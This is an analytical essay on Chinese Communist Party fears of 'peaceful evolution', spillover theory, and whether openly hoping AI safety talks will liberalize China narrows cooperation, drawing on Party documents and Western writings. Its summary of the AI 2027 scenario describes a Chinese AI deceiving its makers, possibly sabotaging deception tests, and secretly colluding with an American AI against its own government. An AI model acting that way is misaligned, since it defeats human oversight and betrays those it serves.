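# Chinese fears of "peaceful evolution" and the scope of AI safety talks with China

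## What "peaceful evolution" and "spillover" mean

Peaceful evolution (*heping yanbian*) is the Chinese Communist Party's name for an alleged Western strategy to end socialist rule gradually and without war. Spillover, a term from the study of international organizations, is the spread of cooperation from one technical field to others and eventually to politics. Peaceful evolution is something the Party fears and spillover is usually something people hope for, but the two overlap. Both can involve foreigners and locals working together on something practical, which changes their habits and expectations and leads to political consequences that were not part of the original agreement.

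Some people in the West who want China to cooperate on AI safety (preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control involving advanced AI systems) also hope that cooperation will make China freer, and some of them say so publicly. The Chinese Communist Party has warned its members about this sort of hope since the 1950s. Anyone negotiating with the Chinese government therefore has to consider whether voicing the hope leads Chinese officials to keep the talks narrow or stay away from them.

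### Change from within

According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Glossary*, a guide to Party vocabulary from an American translation project, the alleged strategy of "peaceful evolution" combines economic pressure, ideological subversion and active support for disaffected Chinese. Mao Zedong took the idea from speeches by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, and Deng Xiaoping revived it after 1989. Chinese writers have since stretched the phrase to cover ordinary cultural and commercial exchange with the outside world as well as secret plots. The mechanism is the same in each case and does not involve a foreign invasion. Chinese students, officials and businesspeople come to want a different system, foreigners encourage them, and eventually too few people are willing to defend the Party.

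Party leaders came to fear peaceful evolution more than invasion. Bo Yibo (1991), in *Memoirs, Chinese Finance Minister Bo Yibo, Excerpt on Preventing 'Peaceful Evolution'*, wrote that hostile powers always try to strangle a newborn socialist state by armed attack, intervention and blockade, as fourteen countries did in Soviet Russia. The Party's founders had spent decades at war and knew how to fight such attacks. But the Berlin Wall fell without an American invasion. A security textbook that two central Party bodies issued to cadres at every level in 2022 says that "the disintegration of sovereign power often begins in the realm of thought." The Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Predominant Position of Political Security*, an introduction to one chapter of that textbook, contrasts this line with Mao's dictum that power grows out of the barrel of a gun.

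The textbook seldom uses "peaceful evolution" because newer terms cover the same ideas. "Political security" means the safety of Party rule and of the socialist system. "Hostile forces" are the foreign and domestic actors who, in the Party's view, want to overthrow it. A "colour revolution" is a mass protest movement that topples a government, as in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. The Party sees foreign sponsors behind such movements.

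### Where the idea of spillover comes from

The classic statement of the hopeful version is David Mitrany's *A Working Peace System* (1943), and the doctrine became known as functionalism. States had by then cooperated for decades on routine matters such as international mail, through the Universal Postal Union, even when their governments were on bad terms. *International Integration*, a 1960s encyclopedia entry by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues, includes P. G. Bock's account of Mitrany's reasoning. Mitrany argued that poverty and disease are among the basic causes of war, and that a world divided by territory deals with them badly. Governments should therefore hand each task to an international agency whose form suits the task. He expected arrangements that worked in one field to become models for others, and the experts who staffed the agencies to develop loyalties wider than the nation.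 The agencies would begin to coordinate, first in pairs and later in groups, and eventually a general political authority would emerge, though Mitrany left that last step vague.

All of this depends on the premise that technical work can proceed before political disputes are settled. The political scientist Inis Claude rejected it, arguing that states would put off welfare matters until they had settled what divided them. Bock concedes that every technical activity has political implications, and that governments that feel those implications step in to change the agency or wreck it. But Bock keeps a weaker version of the premise, in which an activity counts as separate as long as the parties *perceive* it as technical, uncontroversial or unimportant to their main political concerns.

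That amendment matters a great deal for talks with China because, if separateness depends on perception, a participant can destroy it by announcing a political purpose, even if the agreement itself doesn't change. Bock also observes that functional projects attract both practical people who like the immediate benefit and idealists who like where the project might lead. Having both groups as supporters helps at home, but the other government can also hear what the idealists say.

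Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, reworked the theory using a real case. In 1952 six western European states created a common market for coal and steel, and Haas studied its politics in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). Mitrany had imagined a process that technicians would run. Hart writes in *Haas, Ernst B* that Haas instead "allowed politics to push the process forward, backward, and around."

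Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, separate the forces that Haas and a fellow theorist, Leon Lindberg, saw driving integration. One is interdependence. A common market in coal and steel runs badly if each member keeps its own transport policy, so pressure builds to integrate transport as well. Scholars later called this functional spillover. In political spillover, firms, trade unions, parties and civil servants conclude that they can no longer solve their problems at home, so they move part of their activity to the new European level and press their governments to integrate further. In cultivated spillover, the staff of the common institutions broker bargains in which each government gives something up and gains something else, and the institutions' mandate grows in the process. By 1958 the six had moved from coal and steel to a general economic community and a joint atomic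 energy agency.

Haas at first believed that the process would run by itself, and expected a European political community within the Treaty of Rome's twelve-year transitional period. That forecast failed: Charles de Gaulle paralysed the community in 1965–66, and in the mid-1970s Haas declared the theory obsolete, although it revived when European integration picked up again in the 1980s. Stanley Hoffmann had meanwhile argued that success in the "low politics" of trade and welfare would have little effect on the "high politics" that states guard for themselves. Haas denied that the line between the two was so clear, and predicted that Europe would overcome it. Ruggie and three colleagues recount that debate in *Beyond the nation state* (2008), their introduction to a reissue of Haas's 1964 book.

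Haas's own conditions for spillover damage hopes about China more than Hoffmann's objection does. In his part of the encyclopedia entry, Haas wrote that spillover needs elites who recruit widely, hold no rigid ideology and tolerate dissident groups. "Totalitarian elites do not qualify," he added, although he allowed that such elites could integrate with one another if they shared a programme. States with very different elites tend to insist on sovereignty and nonintervention and to settle for minimal common tasks. Defence spills over less readily than trade. A participant may also notice that a modest agreement is having political effects it never intended, decide the agreement was a mistake, and pull back. Haas thought this about as likely as further integration.

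On that reading, the theory predicts that technical cooperation between Washington and Beijing will stay technical. Haas allowed one exception, "a sudden realization of common danger," which might lead to more than minimal cooperation. People who regard advanced AI as a danger to everyone could argue that this exception applies, but it would bring closer cooperation between governments rather than a freer China.

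### What might spill over into what

"Spillover" in discussions of China covers at least three expectations. The most modest is that cooperation in one technical field will spread to others. Two governments that warn each other about AI incidents may find that the warnings are useless without a shared scale of severity, then that the scale needs common tests, and so on. This is Haas's coal-and-transport logic, which doesn't depend on goodwill between the governments.

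Spillover into better relations is closer to Mitrany's idea, and it leaves the political systems on both sides unchanged. Officials who have met every few months for years know whom to call in a crisis and may be less suspicious of the other side's moves.

A separate hope is that contact will spill over into domestic liberalization in China. Laboratories would come to expect outside scrutiny, officials would pick up habits of disclosure, and citizens would ask for more of both. Neither Mitrany nor Haas offers much support for this. They wrote about authority moving from states to common institutions, and Haas considered tolerance of dissent a precondition for that process, whereas here it is the hoped-for result. The expectation owes more to modernization theory, which holds that economic development produces civil society and, in time, democracy.

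Of the three kinds of spillover, the Party calls only domestic liberalization "peaceful evolution." Beijing can want the other two, common technical standards and calmer relations, for its own reasons. In practice the three are hard to separate, because a Chinese security official may resist a harmless next step if it seems to lead toward liberalization.

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute agree to share test questions and scoring rules for checking whether an AI model would help a user build a biological weapon. Their engineers will meet twice a year. The American sponsor tells a newspaper that the agreement is a first step toward openness, because Chinese laboratories will learn to publish their failures and answer to outsiders.

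The sponsor probably means it kindly, and perhaps needs the line to win over sceptics at home. A Chinese official responsible for political security reads it differently. Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors shift their "loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre". An official who fears peaceful evolution could describe the threat in nearly the same words, as Chinese engineers whose professional expectations now come from abroad. Before the interview, the agreement fit easily into the Party's own security categories. In CSIS's translation of the readout from the Politburo's nineteenth study session, Xi Jinping puts political security first and lists AI security separately, under public safety, alongside disaster prevention and food and drugs. The interview gives an opponent of the agreement a reason to treat it as a matter of political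 security instead.

The opponent can narrow the talks instead of ending the agreement. Refusing talks means declining to meet or breaking off. Narrowing them means that the institutes still exchange documents but cancel the visits, a ministry picks the participants, universities drop out, and nobody discusses publication. Narrow talks cover only defined technical or security risks, through measures such as incident alerts or model testing, while broad talks also cover political values, rights or domestic governance. The narrowed agreement may lose little for someone who only wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon, but it loses nearly everything for someone who wanted the openness.

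Refusals to talk are also easier to document than limits on the agenda, because a cancelled meeting makes the news, while a topic that Chinese officials quietly kept off the agenda may leave no trace. A narrow agenda alone proves little about Beijing's fears, since Washington may have wanted a short one too.

### Four questions

The claim that open hopes cost cooperation bundles together several claims, any of which could fail while the others hold. They are easier to test apart:

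1. Does Beijing hold the fear?
2. Does the fear limit cooperation?
3. Does a stated hope add to it?
4. Does a disclaimer reduce it?

The many official warnings about peaceful evolution are weaker evidence that Beijing fears it than they seem, because blaming foreigners for discontent is convenient. The Center for Strategic Translation notes that the vagueness of "hostile forces" lets propagandists imply that domestic opposition has foreign backing without proving it. Instructions to the Party's own cadres are better evidence than speeches aimed at foreigners, and decisions that sacrifice Beijing's other interests are better still.

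A government can fear "peaceful evolution" and still cooperate if it wants the benefits enough or trusts its police to contain the risks. Showing that the fear limits cooperation requires cases where Beijing gave up something it otherwise wanted, and where ordinary motives such as military secrecy or bargaining explain the choice less well.

A stated hope is a public statement by a foreign government, laboratory or writer that cooperation will, or should, liberalize China. American officials were voicing hopes for political change in China before the People's Republic existed. *Maoist Echoes*, from The Scholar's Stage, recounts that in August 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly hoped that China's "democratic individualism" would reassert itself. The effect of such statements is hard to isolate. The 2022 textbook tells cadres that hostile forces "do not rest, not even for a moment,"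 and a reader who believes that will suspect an American sponsor whether or not the sponsor states such a hope. But a quotable statement may matter inside the Chinese government, where officials who favour an agreement have to defend it against colleagues who do not. Comparing similar projects with and without a stated hope would help isolate its effect.

A disclaimer is a public assurance that one does not seek to change the other side's political system. Disclaimers are less credible than stated hopes for such change, so they may not repair any harm those hopes do. A sponsor has little reason to invent a wish for a freer China, whereas one who denies having that wish would do so whether or not the denial were true. The sponsor also cannot bind the next administration or newspaper columnists to the disclaimer.

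## The Party's case that Western engagement is slow subversion

According to the Center for Strategic Translation, Party leaders have held since Mao's time that Western powers are by nature averse to any great power outside the liberal capitalist world. If so, Western governments would be glad to see Party rule end and will help end it where they can. The Party's argument therefore doesn't require a secret plot, and it hardly matters what an individual trader or professor intends.

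Much of this is easy to accept. American leaders did say they wanted communist rule to end, and it did end in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Two further claims are more doubtful: that a single strategy links what different Americans said and did over seventy years, and that foreign contact damaged communist governments more than their own failures did.

### Dulles's speeches and Mao's reading of them

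At a Senate hearing in January 1953, Dulles said that peoples under Soviet rule could gain their freedom by a "process short of war." In December 1958 he told the California Chamber of Commerce that internal pressures were "bound to alter the character of the communist regimes" and that American policy should speed up the change.

Americans saw this as the cautious position, since Dulles was answering people who wanted to roll communism back by force. The speeches that gave the Party its doctrine did not propose engagement with China, which Washington was trying to isolate and kept under a trade embargo throughout.

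Mao did not react at once. Bo attributes the delay to the situation in 1953, when the fighting in Korea had just ended and the first Five-Year Plan was going well. Over the next five years the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin, unrest broke out in Poland and Hungary, and Moscow proposed a joint fleet that Mao saw as a bid to control China's military. In November 1958 Mao told a meeting of regional directors that Dulles was the man really steering American policy, and that one had to read his speeches word by word with an English dictionary.

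A year later Mao called a small meeting in Hangzhou with Premier Zhou Enlai and a few others. He had his secretary, Lin Ke, pick out three of Dulles's speeches from December 1958 and January 1959. Mao reread them, told Lin what he thought, and had him write a commentary to introduce each. The participants received the speeches and commentaries.

In one of the three speeches, to the New York State Bar Association, Dulles had called for law and justice to replace force between states. He added that giving up force meant peaceful change, not keeping the status quo. "Change whom peacefully?" Mao asked the meeting, to laughter. He answered that Washington "wants to keep its order and change our system." This was a reasonable reading of Dulles. He had also said that he expected communism to give way, which made his offer to settle disputes by law look like a threat.

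Mao also applied the idea to other communists, which went beyond what Dulles had said. He thought Khrushchev's speeches reflected the same "peaceful evolution," and told the meeting that China must resist pressure from both Khrushchev and Eisenhower for five to ten years. That summer Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had criticized the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous drive for rapid industrialization and collective farming. Mao took the criticism for a combined attack by enemies at home and abroad, "erroneously" according to Bo, a loyal Party elder. Peng, a marshal who had complained about a domestic policy, was thus the first prominent person to suffer from the doctrine. By May 1960 Mao was telling the head of the Danish Communist Party that Peng led a group of eight "revisionists" among the 192 full and alternate members of the Central Committee.

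Bo's account needs some care. Michael Hunt, a historian of Chinese communist foreign policy, warns in *Constructing a History of Chinese Communist Party Foreign Relations* that Chinese journals of Party history serve elders with "reputations to burnish, causes to advance, and scores to even." Bo published in 1991 with the Central Party School's press, during a new campaign against peaceful evolution, and had good reason to present Mao as far-sighted. Qiang Zhai, the historian who translated and annotated the excerpt, could not identify the speech in which, according to Bo, Dulles called Chinese communism a fading phenomenon. Bo also says Khrushchev attacked China's policies in his talks with Eisenhower at Camp David in 1959, but American records show Khrushchev defending China's position on Taiwan. Still, Bo gives dates and audiences for the three speeches at Hangzhou, and their theme matches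 what Dulles said in public.

### After Tiananmen and the Soviet collapse

Deng revived the idea three months after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. In *We Are Confident That We Can Handle China's Affairs Well*, Deng (1989) told the Chinese-American physicist Tsung-Dao Lee that the West wanted turmoil in China, the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. He said capitalists had once relied on weapons and were now trying peaceful evolution. He also said the United States had coined the expression "waging a world war without gunsmoke" for this, but he named no American who had used it.

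By late November, with the Berlin Wall open, Deng had adopted this line himself. In *We Must Adhere To Socialism and Prevent Peaceful Evolution Towards Capitalism*, Deng (1989) told Julius Nyerere, the former president of Tanzania, that Western countries were staging a "third world war without gunsmoke." He said that one Cold War seemed to be ending but two more had begun, one against the poorer countries of the South and the other against socialism.

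Party writers quote the gunsmoke line more readily than what Deng said around it. He told Nyerere that in eastern Europe "the trouble there started from inside," and said of China's own turmoil that "we ourselves were partly to blame." He listed home-grown failures to Lee, the gravest of them in education, and said that the Party could not blame others. He promised both visitors that the Party would not change its basic line, and told Lee that opening to the outside world would continue. Deng believed that he was in a world war without gunsmoke, yet *Sino-American relations must be improved* (Deng, 1989) records that seventeen days after the Nyerere talk he told President George H. W. Bush's special envoy that relations with Washington "must eventually be improved."

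After the Soviet Union ended in 1991, Party leaders still disagreed about what to learn from eastern Europe. *Deng's Last Campaign* (Roderick MacFarquhar, 1992) describes two camps. Deng Xiaoping thought that radical economic reform and opening to the world were the only way to avoid the Soviet Communist Party's fate. Chen Yun, a Party elder of comparable standing, thought that capitalist practices and foreign influence were undermining communist rule. Chen's follower Deng Liqun wanted the Party to adopt class struggle against peaceful evolution as a second "center" of its work, alongside economic development, but Deng Xiaoping won the argument in 1992.

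Both camps feared the same outcome but drew opposite conclusions about foreigners. Outsiders therefore cannot predict much about how much contact an official will accept just from knowing that the official believes in peaceful evolution. An official who thinks poverty will bring the Party down has a reason to want foreign trade and technology, and may accept considerable political risk to get them.

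The colour revolutions of 2003 and 2004 also made the threat seem more immediate. In Bo's account, Dulles put his hopes in the third and fourth generations, the grandchildren of the revolutionaries. But the governments of Georgia and Ukraine, neither of them communist, fell within weeks. For a Chinese security official, foreign-funded groups that could turn an ordinary grievance into mass protests were now a greater danger than young people slowly losing interest in socialism. Slow persuasion still mattered because it supplied the people who would organize the protests and the officials who would decline to disperse them.

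### Document No. 9

On 22 April 2013, five months after Xi Jinping became Party leader, the Central Committee's General Office sent a notice on the "ideological sphere" to provinces, ministries and army headquarters. It is known as Document 9 because it was the ninth such paper that year. ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) gives the full text in English.

The General Office warned officials against seven currents of thought:

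- Western constitutional democracy, including the separation of powers and independent courts;
- "universal values," the claim that Western freedom, democracy and human rights apply to everyone;
- civil society, as a way to push the Party out of local leadership;
- neoliberal economics, including calls to privatize state firms;
- Western ideas of journalism, which reject Party control of the media;
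- "historical nihilism," meaning accounts of the past that discredit the Party's record;
- doubts about reform and opening, or about whether China is still socialist.

Under each heading, the General Office gave examples of statements it considered wrong. One example under "universal values" is that "Reform and Opening is just a process of gradually accepting universal rights." Many Western supporters of trade with China have said nearly the same thing as praise. The General Office presented it as part of an effort to replace socialist values with Western ones. A cadre who had studied the notice would recognize a foreigner's stated hope for China as something the Party had told him to resist.

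In the notice, the General Office accused Western embassies, consulates, media and NGOs inside China of spreading Western values "under various covers" and cultivating "anti-government forces." The government followed up in 2016 with a law on foreign NGOs. The notice does not warn against scientific or military exchanges. It ends with four sets of orders, which cover Party leadership over ideology, the training of cadres, control of the media, and the policing of public and online speech. None of them requires officials to break off contact with foreigners.

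The targets were largely Chinese, and not all of them were liberals. The seventh heading covers people who say that reform has gone too far and call the result "Capitalist Socialism." Elsewhere the General Office listed online campaigns against corruption and demands that officials disclose their assets among the latest efforts of "Western anti-China forces" and domestic dissidents. Officials who did not want to disclose their assets could use that classification to discredit the demands.

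The notice is still some of the better evidence that the fear is real, because the General Office did not write it for the public. *Mingjing*, a Chinese-language magazine in the United States, published the text in September 2013, and ChinaFile's editors judged it authentic. The authorities more or less confirmed this when they detained the journalist Gao Yu for leaking what the state news agency, Xinhua, called a "highly confidential document." The Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts* reports that her lawyer all but acknowledged that it was Document No. 9. In 2013 ChinaFile's editors could not tell whether the notice reflected the views of one faction or of the whole leadership, although its opening lines record the leadership's approval. ChinaFile's *Document 9 10 years later* (2023) treated it as having set the tone for Xi's rule.

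### *Silent Contest*

Suspicion of exchanges themselves is much plainer in *Silent Contest* (*Jiaoliang wusheng*), a 92-minute film that China's National Defense University produced in June 2013. The credits also name the army's General Staff Department and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Copies spread on the Chinese internet that October.

The narrator begins by comparing American dealings with China to a transgene, a piece of one organism's DNA inserted into another. The film claims that a transgene seems to make a small improvement but destroys the original character of the species and puts the new one under the control of whoever made the change. The filmmakers accuse the Ford Foundation and the Carter Center of using work on village elections and local government to reach the grassroots. They also count military-to-military exchanges and crisis communications among Washington's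 tactics, although the leaders of both countries publicly supported such contacts.

That last charge is the part of the Party's case closest to AI safety talks. A line of communication between two armed forces has a narrow purpose, and both sides gain if it prevents an accidental war. The filmmakers objected because the officers who use it get to know Americans, and changing the agenda would not prevent that.

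Some of the film's evidence is poor. Its best-known passage quotes ten "commandments" from an alleged CIA handbook, including advice on distracting the young with sport, pornography and superstition. The film's official standing is also uncertain. *Global Times*, a Party tabloid, attributed it to a few nationalist academics. J. Michael Cole, a commentator on Taiwan and China, saw it as a move in an internal Party argument, not as policy. Andrew Chubb, who studies Chinese military propaganda, thought it merely repeated the long-standing politically correct view of relations with America. He also doubted that it had leaked by accident, since censors could have removed it at once. On any of these readings, senior officers were willing to use a film to attack the kind of contact their own leaders had endorsed. That supports the idea that Chinese officials who favour talks have reason to fear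 some of their colleagues, though it does not show that those colleagues usually prevail.

### The wording in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025). Von Sydow (2025) points out in *Sources of instability* that white papers are tools of public communication. This one is specific about foreign threats and vague about domestic ones. In it, the government pledges to guard against forces that would "Westernize and divide" China in the name of democracy, freedom and human rights, and against attempts to incite "color revolutions" and "street politics." It also describes political security as the "lifeline" of national security as a whole.

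In the passage most relevant to cooperation, the government undertook to block the pathways along which risks pass from one field to another, and to stop non-political risks from growing into political ones. The Chinese text includes the phrase "avoid cross-infection," which the official English version leaves out. In effect, the government was telling its officials to watch for spillover into politics and stop it, which gives them a rule to cite against any agreement whose sponsors advertise wider effects.

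A research paper for Japan's air force concludes from the white paper and similar texts that Beijing is more averse to American influence aimed at China's political security than to any other kind.

In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote more bluntly in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026) that anti-China forces had "not for a single moment relaxed" their strategy of Westernizing and splitting the country, and that their target was Party leadership and the socialist system. The article appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, whose contents members generally treat as political guidance, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026). Trivium China's summary, *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), lists foreign-backed subversion first among the six categories of threat, ahead of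 espionage and the contest over technology.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology's propaganda department reprinted the full Chinese text the following month as study material. Chen calls for a "steel Great Wall" to protect political security from outside threats, and for removing the "soil and conditions" that threaten it at home. He repeats the white paper's instruction to keep risks in other fields from spreading into politics. He also wants the major powers to talk more, manage their differences and expand practical cooperation. He evidently considers these goals compatible, and they are as long as the cooperation stays practical.

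The phrase "peaceful evolution" does not appear in Chen's article, in Document No. 9 or in the white paper's passages on political security. Newer terms have replaced it, as in the 2022 textbook, though the Center for Strategic Translation finds that the danger they describe has changed little. The older imagery is still in use. Xinhua's think tank issued a report in September 2025 on American "colonization of the mind," and Xinhua's account of it opens with the line that war in the realm of thought has no gunsmoke.

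The change of vocabulary has widened the doctrine. The Party used "peaceful evolution" to accuse particular foreigners of pursuing a particular aim. It now speaks of "political security", a condition that it must preserve and that almost anything can endanger, whether or not a foreigner is involved. A bank failure or an epidemic would count as a threat if it turned people against the government.

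### One plan, or many remarks

The Party's evidence for a lasting strategy consists of things that different people said and did for different reasons. Dulles was defending containment. Foundations that worked on village elections had the cooperation of Chinese officials, and embassies represented administrations that disagreed with one another about China. The Party can treat all this as a single plan only by assuming that people who want the same result are coordinating.

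In 2025 the United States closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, and cut back the agency that runs its overseas broadcasters, as a government giving up on ideological influence might do. Xinhua's writers treated the disclosures that accompanied the closure as the tip of an iceberg. Seven months later Chen wrote that the strategy had not let up for a moment. If these cuts do not count against the theory, it is hard to think what would, and a foreign sponsor's assurances are unlikely to persuade those who hold it.

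American agencies still give the Party new material for this argument. In February 2026 the CIA published a Chinese-language video that appealed to disaffected officers for information on China's leaders and armed forces. According to AFP's *Beijing vows 'measures' after CIA Chinese-language recruitment ad* (2026), the foreign ministry promised to combat "infiltration and sabotage." Recruiting spies differs from hoping that trade will make people freer, and Chen lists espionage separately from subversion. But both depend on Chinese citizens who have lost faith in the Party, and a security officer could understandably see the exchange student and the disaffected colonel as stages of one process.

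### How far leaders believe it

Sceptics can point out that the doctrine has been very useful to whoever was in charge. Mao used it against Peng, and Deng used the related charge of "bourgeois liberalization" against Zhao Ziyang, the general secretary who had sided with the protesters in 1989. Deng used the term to mean opposition to Party leadership and socialism.

The Party's secrecy is some evidence that its fear of subversion is sincere. Mao first raised "peaceful evolution" with a handful of senior colleagues, and the General Office tried to keep Document No. 9 from the public. If the Party had only wanted a foreign scapegoat, it would have publicized the threat. But leaders also need to discipline their own officials, and a confidential warning about enemies is an effective way to do that, whether or not the leaders believe all of it.

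Deng's talks in 1989 suggest a position between sincere belief in a plot and simple pretence. He thought the West wanted the Party gone and that the Party was vulnerable, but he saw its main weakness as domestic and kept seeking foreign business. Leaders who think this way will accept contact that brings them something they need, and will watch it closely.

Officials who meet with foreigners may care less about what they privately believe than about the penalty for seeming lax. Deng told Nyerere that two general secretaries had lost their posts because they failed to deal with bourgeois liberalization.

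## The case for hoping openly that cooperation will change China

Chinese officials who need to show vigilance can find plenty to quote in American writing about AI, but very little of it concerns safety talks. One writer might hope that the talks themselves will weaken the Party's hold on power. Another might hope that democracies will win the contest over AI and use their lead to spread their system. A third may expect AI to bring down the Party without proposing that anyone help. A security official in Beijing could call all three views peaceful evolution, but only the first treats political change as a purpose of the talks.

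### Amodei's "eternal 1991"

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what could go right with AI. Its section on peace and governance proposes an "entente strategy," in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that backed its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing with democracies in exchange for those benefits.

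Amodei wrote that if all this worked, the result might be an "eternal 1991," in which democracies keep the upper hand and Francis Fukuyama's idea of a final triumph of liberal democracy comes true. Many Americans remember 1991 as the year they won the Cold War, but the Party remembers it as the year the Soviet Union ended. That makes the phrase especially ill-suited to a Chinese audience, though Amodei was not writing for one.

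He treated politics inside each country as a separate problem. He thought democracies with the best AI could offer information and AI services that autocracies "lack the technical ability to block or monitor." He imagined everyone carrying an AI more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia, and thought it could put "a wind at the backs of dissidents and reformers across the world." The passage does not name China, but giving everyone an AI protest organizer that censors cannot block is very close to what the Party means by a foreign-sponsored colour revolution.

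Amodei did not predict any of this. He saw "no strong reason" to think AI would favour democracy by itself, and worried that it would help propaganda and surveillance more. He also noted that American policymakers had once expected free trade to liberalize China, and "that very much didn't happen." He put his hope in a democratic lead that people would have to fight for, and did not expect contact with China to change the country.

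Three months later Anders Corr, publisher of the *Journal of Political Risk*, applied the essay to China by name in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr 2025). He suggested offering Beijing the civilian benefits of AI if it stopped aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat censorship, and Chinese citizens could build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. Corr wanted the G7 and NATO to set up a joint task force to carry this out within months. Many of these details are Corr's own, but the headline attributes the plan to Amodei, which shows how little control an author has over how others use a general hope about autocracies.

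Amodei himself was blunter in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He ranked the Party first among the actors he feared might use AI to seize or entrench power, ahead of democratic governments and AI companies. He said he supported "the many brave dissidents within China" and wanted democracies to use AI in their intelligence work to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside." He also raised a stronger version of his position, that people cannot accept autocracy once AI is powerful enough.

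He called himself a sceptic about most kinds of cooperation, with a possible exception for biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. That exception relies on self-preservation and does not depend on any change in Chinese politics.

Anthropic's own position is narrower. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, it supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts and expects this to go best when the United States has a large lead. The benefit it names is more influence over AI safety in China, and it does not mention how China is governed in that discussion. It adds that it does "not seek to undermine the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people." This assurance leaves out the Party, which the paper describes as among the greatest threats to a good outcome if it leads in AI.

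A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a coalition that would leave each member "full authority over its own affairs." Members would still have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. China could join in principle, but the Party would first have to give up surveillance that it considers necessary for political security.

### The fall of the Party in *AI 2027*

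Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, and has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, an American company pauses to make its AI trustworthy and then regains its lead. China's leading company also has an untrustworthy AI but cannot risk a pause, and the Party settles for a quick fix that fails.

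At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats warn that the Chinese AI is probably deceiving its makers and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then suggest tests that China can run itself, but these find no sign of deception, perhaps because the AI has sabotaged them.

In July the Chinese AI secretly offers the American one a deal. The Chinese AI is indifferent to China and aims to acquire resources in space. In exchange for an extra few per cent of those resources, it will let the Americans replace China's government. The two systems draft a public peace treaty as a decoy. A new jointly designed AI, running on new chips in both countries, will enforce both the treaty and the secret deal. The American system reports all of this to the White House, while Beijing hears only about the treaty.

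Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread in China, and the Party's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A "bloodless, and drone-assisted coup" follows, and then elections. Countries join a world government with United Nations branding and "obvious US control."

An appendix describes the scenario as "a forecast, not a recommendation," and the slowdown ending isn't an argument for liberalizing China through dialogue. Nobody in it changes their political views because they met a foreign engineer. But a Chinese official has a particular reason to remember this story, because the treaty that calms the AI race is also used to betray the Party. Calling the story a forecast would not reassure an official whose job is to prevent that outcome.

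### China's government in Plan A

The same team, the AI Futures Project, took a very different approach in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), which is "a recommendation, not a prediction." Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote parts of the new scenario, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China put almost all their AI chips in data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. They raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts and spend several years learning to make stronger systems safe.

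Each country regulates its own companies and can give its AIs its own values or leave that choice to companies and individuals. Around 2040, if the AIs have proved trustworthy, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, but humans keep control of policy. In China, Alexander writes, that means the "paramount leader" still makes the day-to-day decisions. One-man rule therefore survives more than a decade of the closest cooperation the authors could devise.

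Alexander says the authors assumed America would behave wisely but required other countries to act believably, and they spent much of their effort explaining why China would agree. They thought Beijing would share some of Washington's fears and would welcome an enforced tie in a race it was losing. An offer that also required political reform would have been much harder to make believable.

Kokotajlo models cooperation between the United States and China on the American-Soviet alliance of the Second World War. In an *80,000 Hours Podcast* interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), he recalled that the two governments planned a war together while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. He imagines hundreds of Chinese and American officials in constant contact. The comparison suits a plan with no political conditions, since Soviet rule outlasted the alliance by more than four decades.

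The Party would still have reasons to worry about Plan A. Laboratories would publish how they train their models and what values they put into them, and the resulting AIs would be available to everyone worldwide. Asked about life in the late 2030s, Kokotajlo predicted that political factions would be "totally destroyed and rebuilt" and that many ideologies might wither. He did not single out China, but a Party theorist would be unlikely to welcome that prediction.

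*AI 2040* puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the problem is relative power. Washington probably won't accept a deal that lets Chinese firms catch up, and Beijing would see one that preserves a decisive American lead as "technologically enforced containment." If so, leaving China's political system alone removes only one obstacle to a deal.

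Few prominent people in this debate say publicly that AI safety talks will liberalize China. Amodei wants a freer China but expects little from talks, and Kokotajlo's team wants an enormous agreement under which China's leader would stay in office. The hope may be more common in private or among people who publish less.

### Reasons for saying it openly

Few people say openly that they hope cooperation will change China, so few have had to defend saying it. But a defence is possible, and parts of it are good.

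One argument is about domestic politics. Any serious agreement will need support in Congress, and if a president asks legislators to let a rival catch up, they will want something in return. A freer China would be a large return. Presidents have sold engagement this way before, as Bill Clinton did with trade. But Amodei and many others now cite the trade promise as a failure, so a senator who remembers it may trust a new agreement less if its supporters make the same pitch.

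Even if the negotiators never raise the question, someone at a hearing will also ask whether the agreement helps to keep the Party in power. If officials deny hoping that cooperation will change China and the hope later leaks, it will look much more like a plot than if it had been public all along. Amodei has defended his public warnings about AI on similar grounds, calling the concern they cause "democratic accountability working as it should." He was talking about the risks of AI, but voters have as good a claim to know what their government expects from a foreign agreement.

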